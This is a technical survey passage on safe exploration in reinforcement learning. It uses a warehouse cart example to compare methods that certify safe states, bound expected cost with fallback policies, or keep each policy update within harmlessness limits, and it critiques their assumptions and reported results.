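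For longer episodes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SCOPE, designs the behaviour policy backwards from the last step. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities that minimise the variance of the estimate of the candidate's performance, subject to a limit on expected cost. On grids with up to 27,000 states, the resulting policy incurred about 15% less cost per episode than the candidate, while a design that ignored safety incurred about 60% more. SCOPE needed a total cost of 425 units to match the accuracy that the candidate's own episodes gave for 1,000 units, and the design without a safety constraint needed 880. On five simulated robots, SCOPE reduced total cost by between 25% and 57.5%.

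SCOPE's limit is relative to the candidate, so it does not provide the floor that the cart's owner wants. Even at its strictest setting, it allows the policy that collects the data to be as dangerous as the candidate. Chen and colleagues add that the design may be inaccurate when there are too few recorded data, and recommend running the candidate itself in that case. This is reasonable if the candidate would have run anyway, but not if the owner wants evidence before the first run. They mention that one could use a fixed limit instead, although there may be no policy that satisfies it.

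*SaVeR* (2024) measures safety against a baseline and builds up a safety budget, as conservative bandit algorithms do. One version of its algorithm, which assumes that the reward variances are known, runs the most informative policy whenever the budget is positive and the baseline otherwise. It also sets aside at most $\sqrt{K}$ of its $K$ episodes, or 100 of 10,000, to learn how safe each action is. The owner gets informative data without falling behind the baseline by more than the allowance in total, but individual episodes can still be much worse than the baseline.

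## Avoiding dangerous states within an episode

A performance floor still allows rare catastrophes, so an owner who has only one cart, or whose staff walk in the aisles, needs protection at every step. Some methods certify each state as safe before the agent enters it. Others let the designer assign a cost to dangerous states and keep the expected cost of every episode below a limit. Both approaches require a safe state or policy to start from, and some reason to expect that what the agent learns there also holds nearby.

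### Certifying neighbouring states

Suppose the cart can measure how well its wheels grip the floor, and it skids wherever the grip is below 5 on some scale. The owner also knows that the grip never changes by more than 2 points per metre. Measurements at one spot show a grip of at least 6.0, which is 1.0 above the threshold. Even if the grip falls as fast as it can, it takes 0.5 metres to reach 5, so every point within 0.5 metres is safe. In general, the agent may enter a state $s$ if some certified state $s'$ satisfies

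$$l(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is the lower bound on safety at $s'$, $L$ is the slope limit (or Lipschitz constant) and $h$ is the threshold.

The cart can now drive 0.4 metres and measure again. If the lower bound on grip there is 5.9, the new reading certifies another 0.45 metres, and the safe region extends 0.85 metres from the first spot. If the lower bound is only 5.2, the reading certifies just 0.1 metres more. The region grows quickly across good floor and slowly near a slippery patch. If the cart could move only between grid cells 0.6 metres apart, the first reading would certify no neighbouring cell and exploration would end.

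This rule comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to estimate the value at every point, with an error range. It suits problems such as tuning a machine's settings, where one can try any certified option next, whatever one tried before.

A cart can't jump between states like this. Suppose a ramp has good grip all the way down but is too steep for the cart to climb. Every point on the ramp passes the test, yet a cart that rolls down may end up in a corner with no certified next move. SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions: the agent must be able to reach a new state from the certified region, and to get back through certified states.

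Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements within a fixed radius. Their method keeps running totals for each grid cell and changes only those near the latest measurement, so update time does not grow with the amount of data. The agent goes to the most uncertain certified state that borders possibly safe ones, takes a measurement, and repeats this until little uncertainty remains, and then pursues reward within the certified region. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, assuming that it knows where each action leads and has a valid slope limit.

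A local average also mixes in readings from places that are more or less safe than the cell being estimated. The error is at most $L\lambda$ plus a noise term, where $\lambda$ is the radius, and more data shrink only the noise term. With the settings in the experiments, the error bound cannot fall below 0.08. This makes the method more cautious than earlier methods, and it needs more iterations to expand the safe region.

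On a map of Martian terrain where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the new method explored in 0.79 seconds and never entered an unsafe state. A Gaussian-process method from 2020 took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once. The results also list 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the older one, but the grid had only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells. The older method also ran with a rule that stops expansion early. The gain in speed is therefore much better supported than the gain in coverage.

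In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) consider systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind, without assuming that the agent knows where its actions lead. Their method starts with as few as one safe control and expands a set of safe controls instead of safe states. For each new control, the program estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at each moment, and the probability that it ends somewhere from which a reset is possible. It runs the control only if the lower bounds on both are high enough. The reset is the way back, and it may be available only some of the time. For example, operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only before an irreversible reaction begins.

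This safety condition applies to each step separately, which can make it weak. A cart that is safe with probability 95% at each of the 20 steps in a shift could still be in danger at one step of every shift. If the danger is a crash that the cart cannot recover from, the cart is safe for the whole shift with probability 95%, because a cart that is unharmed at the last step was unharmed throughout.

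### Improving the model and the safe region together

When an agent has to learn where its actions lead, a better model lets it certify more states, and those states provide data for an even better model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, build a method around this cycle. Their model lists a set of possible next states for each state and action. An action is safe only if every next state on its list meets the safety constraint and also offers a safe action. The method then repeats these steps:

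1. Find the largest safe region under the current model.
2. Try every safe action in that region and record where it leads.
3. Use the slope limit to remove impossible next states from the lists outside the region.
4. Stop when neither the region nor the model changes.

Suppose a push from one position carries the cart to the 2.0-metre mark, and the slope limit is 1.5. The same push from a position 0.2 metres away must end within 0.3 metres of that mark. If the earlier model gave a range of 1.0 to 3.0 metres for this second position, the range shrinks to 1.7 to 2.3 metres. A push that might have carried the cart over an edge at 2.5 metres is now certified as safe, even though the cart has never tried it from the second position.

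Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The process ends when neither can improve the other, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. Even then, the safe region may not include every truly safe state. Removing every impossible next state is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm removes only those that fail a simpler test.

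In simulations, the algorithm never broke a constraint. It found all of the largest possible safe region for a simple moving object and about 96% of it for a unicycle steering around an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. These problems were small and had no randomness. The method also assumes that the agent can start an experiment in any state, which a warehouse cart usually can't do.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety

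A robot with dozens of continuous measurements has too many states to certify one by one. Model-based methods instead evaluate complete policies in a set of models that all fit the data, using the worst case for safety and the best case for reward. Suppose three models of the warehouse are plausible, and the owner accepts an average of 0.5 damaged parcels per shift. One new policy would damage 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 parcels, depending on the model. The agent does not run it because the worst case exceeds the limit, even though the average across models is 0.4. Another policy would damage at most 0.3 parcels and has a possible return of 0.50, 0.60 or 0.80. The agent treats that policy as worth 0.80 and runs it. If 0.50 turns out to be correct, the agent has lost some return but stayed within the damage limit.

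Optimism about reward may not be enough to find the best policy. Certifying that policy as safe could require data from a part of the warehouse where the cart earns little, and an agent that follows reward would never go there. ActSafe (As and colleagues, ICLR 2025) therefore ignores reward at first. It runs safe policies that visit the places where its model is most uncertain, which enlarges the set of policies it can certify, and then pursues reward. It guarantees near-optimal performance only for the final policy, so returns can be very poor during the first phase.

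ActSafe and the methods described below limit the expected cost of an episode. This guarantee is weaker than certifying every state as safe, but it can still make dangerous states rare. For example, if each step in a dangerous state costs 1 and the expected undiscounted total cost is at most 0.01, the agent enters such states in at most 1% of episodes.

### SOOPER and its fallback policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that needs no separate phase without reward. SOOPER begins with a cautious *prior policy*, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. The prior may perform poorly, but it must meet the cost limit in every model that is plausible at the start. A second policy learns to collect more reward, and the agent returns to the prior whenever the second policy's next action could incur too much cost.

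Before each action $a_t$, the agent checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < b$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $b$ is the limit. $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior to the end of the episode. It includes a penalty for every step where the model's predictions are uncertain. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the prior's action.

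Suppose the limit is 0.5 damaged parcels and, ignoring discounting, the cart has already damaged the equivalent of 0.2 parcels. Taking a shortcut and then following the prior policy would add at most 0.25, for a total of 0.45, so the cart can take the shortcut. A faster shortcut might add 0.35, for a total of 0.55, so the cart follows the prior policy instead. As the model improves, the amount added to the damage estimate for uncertainty shrinks, and the faster shortcut may fall within the limit.

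The second policy trains in the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as an action would trigger the fallback, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid the fallback when it can collect more reward without it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because data from those states helps certify more actions. In tests without these early endings, the policy could not learn that it was triggering the fallback and failed to reach the best safe performance.

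Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the regret over $N$ episodes by a multiple of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment from its data. This quantity also grows with $N$. The average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires a very smooth environment. When it does, the bound covers performance during learning as well as at the end.

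The experiments compared SOOPER with an earlier fallback method, SAILR, and two standard algorithms for constrained problems. All started from the same prior, trained on slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks, and it matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed safe while learning to swing up a pole from camera images. These costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes, which is the right measure for a limit on expected cost but would not reveal an individual dangerous episode.

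In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a higher safety cost at higher speeds. SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator and learned on the real car. Averaged over five training runs, it earned about twice as much reward as the prior and stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also improved safely on a prior trained from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

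A good prior also speeds up learning. In one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues replaced the fallback with a hand-written rule that only braked. The agent remained safe but learned more slowly, because braking doesn't bring it closer to the goal.

### Checking a policy in every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty can be more cautious than necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample several complete models from the plausible ones and run a policy only if it meets the cost limit in every sampled model. They tighten the limit slightly to allow for the difference between the true environment and the closest sampled model. They update each model as the agent collects data.

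The proof of safety requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. Suppose a random model has a 10% chance of being close enough for one variable. A sample of 29 models then has a 95% chance of including a close one. If a model must be close for five independent variables, its chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and the sample needs about 300,000 models for the same 95% chance. With 45 variables, the number the car observed in the hardware test, it would need about $3 \times 10^{45}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large, but found that far fewer models were enough in practice. The evidence that the method is safe in practice therefore comes more from experiments than from this proof.

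The method also explores differently, requiring each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty instead of using a bonus. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the agent runs it. If no safe policy can, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring. On a simulated pendulum, the method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

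The method stayed within the cost limit on the pendulum and on a pole-balancing cart, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. On a real race car, the full method stayed within the limit over three runs, and the version that checked only the average model had higher costs.

The guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the cart can pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right, but any policy in between hits it. If the initial policy passes on the left, the guarantee covers only policies that pass on the left. The best of those might be worth 0.70, while the best on the right is worth 0.80. The algorithm may still find the better route, because it considers any policy that passes the check in every model, but the proof does not guarantee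 this.

### What several separate starting policies would add

The theorem covers every policy connected to any of the initial policies, so a second safe starting policy that passes on the right would extend the guarantee to the policy worth 0.80. More starting policies that pass on the left would not extend it. Variety among vetted policies can make new candidates easier to test, but here it can also bring a new region under the guarantee.

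The starting policy has to meet the cost limit in every model that is plausible at the start, so passing a test against the performance floor is not enough. If the right-hand route has a long safe record, the owner would need to use that record to rule out the models in which the route is dangerous.

Separate starts can also help certify the space between them. Suppose two safe regions are 0.9 metres apart, and the grip at both edges is at least 1.0 above the threshold. With a slope limit of 2 per metre, each edge certifies 0.5 metres, so together they cover the gap, which neither could do alone. But if part of the gap remains uncertified, a cart that starts on one side can't collect data on the other unless someone carries it across. The method of Murali and colleagues requires the agent to drive to each measurement through certified states, and Yang and colleagues note that the agent needs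 a new start inside a separate region to explore it.

SOOPER uses one prior. An agent with two could fall back on whichever has the lower pessimistic cost from its current state, which should let it try more actions safely. Wendl and colleagues tested three priors with different levels of caution on one task, one at a time. Each led to optimal performance without breaking the limit, but the results don't show what combining them would add.

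### Keeping every update within the limit

Methods without a model of the environment can try to stay safe by taking careful steps. *Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, extends trust-region methods to problems with a cost limit. In each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the old policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. Even if it solves this problem exactly, the true cost can exceed the limit. The bound is

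$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le b + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_c$$

where $D$ is the largest average KL divergence allowed in one update and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $D = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, the excess could be as high as 2.7, when the cart's limit is only 0.5.

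The practical version also uses approximations like those in TRPO. If an update produces a policy that breaks the limit, the next update is meant to reduce the violation, but by then the agent has already run the unsafe policy. Vignola and colleagues include constrained policy optimisation among the methods that ensure safety only at convergence and may break constraints before then.

*Primal-dual* methods, another common approach, penalize cost with a weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The policy tends to swing back and forth across the limit because the weight rises only after a violation has begun.

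*Barrier methods* try to prevent the first violation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply one to training in which people compare a system's answers for helpfulness and judge whether they are harmless. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which a policy meets its $i$-th harmlessness requirement. The method maximises

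$$\text{helpfulness} + \eta \sum_i \ln m_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. When a margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the push away from that limit becomes ten times as strong.

A large enough step could still jump over the barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore use lower bounds on the margins and upper bounds on how fast they are changing to choose a step that cannot shrink any margin by more than half. They are equally careful with the slightly altered policies that the method runs to find which direction to move in, since people see the answers from those policies too. With high probability, every policy that runs meets every requirement. However, the requirements apply to averages, so a policy that meets them can still give some harmful answers.

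In an artificial problem with three requirements, the barrier method never violated a requirement in ten runs, while about two thirds of the primal-dual method's policies violated at least one. The barrier method's smallest margin was 0.048, thousands of times larger than the proof guarantees. The guaranteed margin is so small because it shrinks very quickly as the number of requirements grows. In a second test, both methods trained eight parameters added to a small language model, with simulated human judges.

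| Language-model test | Barrier method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies with an estimated margin below zero | None | 43.5% |
| Smallest estimated margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start for the barrier method) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

Even the primal-dual policies that met the requirement had an average helpfulness of 2.86. If only the final policy matters, it may therefore be better to allow violations during training and select a safe policy afterwards. The barrier method is for cases where people are exposed to the policies during training. Its theory also requires a lot of feedback. Halving the acceptable error multiplies the main term in the number of human judgments by 256.

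### When the assumptions are false

The slope limit fails wherever safety changes abruptly. The floor of a loading dock can have excellent grip right up to the edge. If the cart measures a grip 1.0 above the threshold and uses a slope limit of 2 per metre, it will certify the next 0.5 metres as safe, even if the edge is 0.3 metres away. In the test on Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues used the same slope limit as on an artificial grid and did not show that the terrain satisfies it. The test had no violations, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that the proof applies.

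A slope limit that is too high keeps the agent safe but can stop it from learning. Yang and colleagues measured this for the simple moving object, whose true slope limit is 1.73:

| Slope limit used | Share of the largest possible safe region found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the limit by 16% was enough to end exploration almost immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high limit and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. But an owner who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and exploration will seem to go better as the limit becomes unsafe. An owner can estimate the limit from the steepest changes in recorded data, but those data come mostly from places already thought safe, and the steepest change may be elsewhere. The table covers only limits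 at or above the true value, so it shows how much caution restricts exploration but not how dangerous it is to set the limit too low.

The model-based methods also need calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the truth must lie within the model's plausible range. The practical versions of SOOPER and the sampling method train several neural networks and use the disagreement between their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. If all the networks were trained only on data from dry floors, they may all predict that the cart can brake in two metres, and all be wrong on a wet floor. SOOPER would then add almost no penalty for uncertainty, and checking every sampled model would not help either. A wrong model does no harm if its worst prediction is at least as bad as what happens, but nobody can confirm that in places without data.

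The version that checked only the average model committed violations because it ignored uncertainty. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a larger penalty for uncertainty made SOOPER stay within the cost limit more reliably but lowered its rewards. SOOPER also remained safe when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although its prior was trained without these errors and its theory assumes a different kind of noise. But the agent could observe the errors as it learned. None of these tests reproduces the wet-floor case, in which all the networks make confident but wrong predictions about something absent from their training data.

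Wrongly assuming that the starting point is safe is probably the most dangerous error, because every later certificate depends on that assumption. If the first "safe" state is unsafe, the agent is in danger before it has learned anything. If SOOPER's prior is unsafe, the agent switches to an unsafe policy when it needs a safe one. SOOPER's robustness test does not show what happens in that case, because all three priors it used were cautious enough to meet the limit.

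A safe starting area can also be too small for the agent to expand much. For the simple moving object, Yang and colleagues gave the agent exact knowledge of a small area around the object's resting point. The agent found less than 1% of the possible safe region when it started with the smallest areas, but all of it when the starting area was slightly larger.

If the baseline policy is already in use, its owner can gather evidence about its safety by running it. After 299 shifts without a dangerous event, the owner can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1% per shift, provided conditions stay the same. This applies only to shifts that the baseline controls from the start. SOOPER may switch to the baseline after the learning policy has taken the cart somewhere the baseline never goes, and the baseline's safety there depends on the model.
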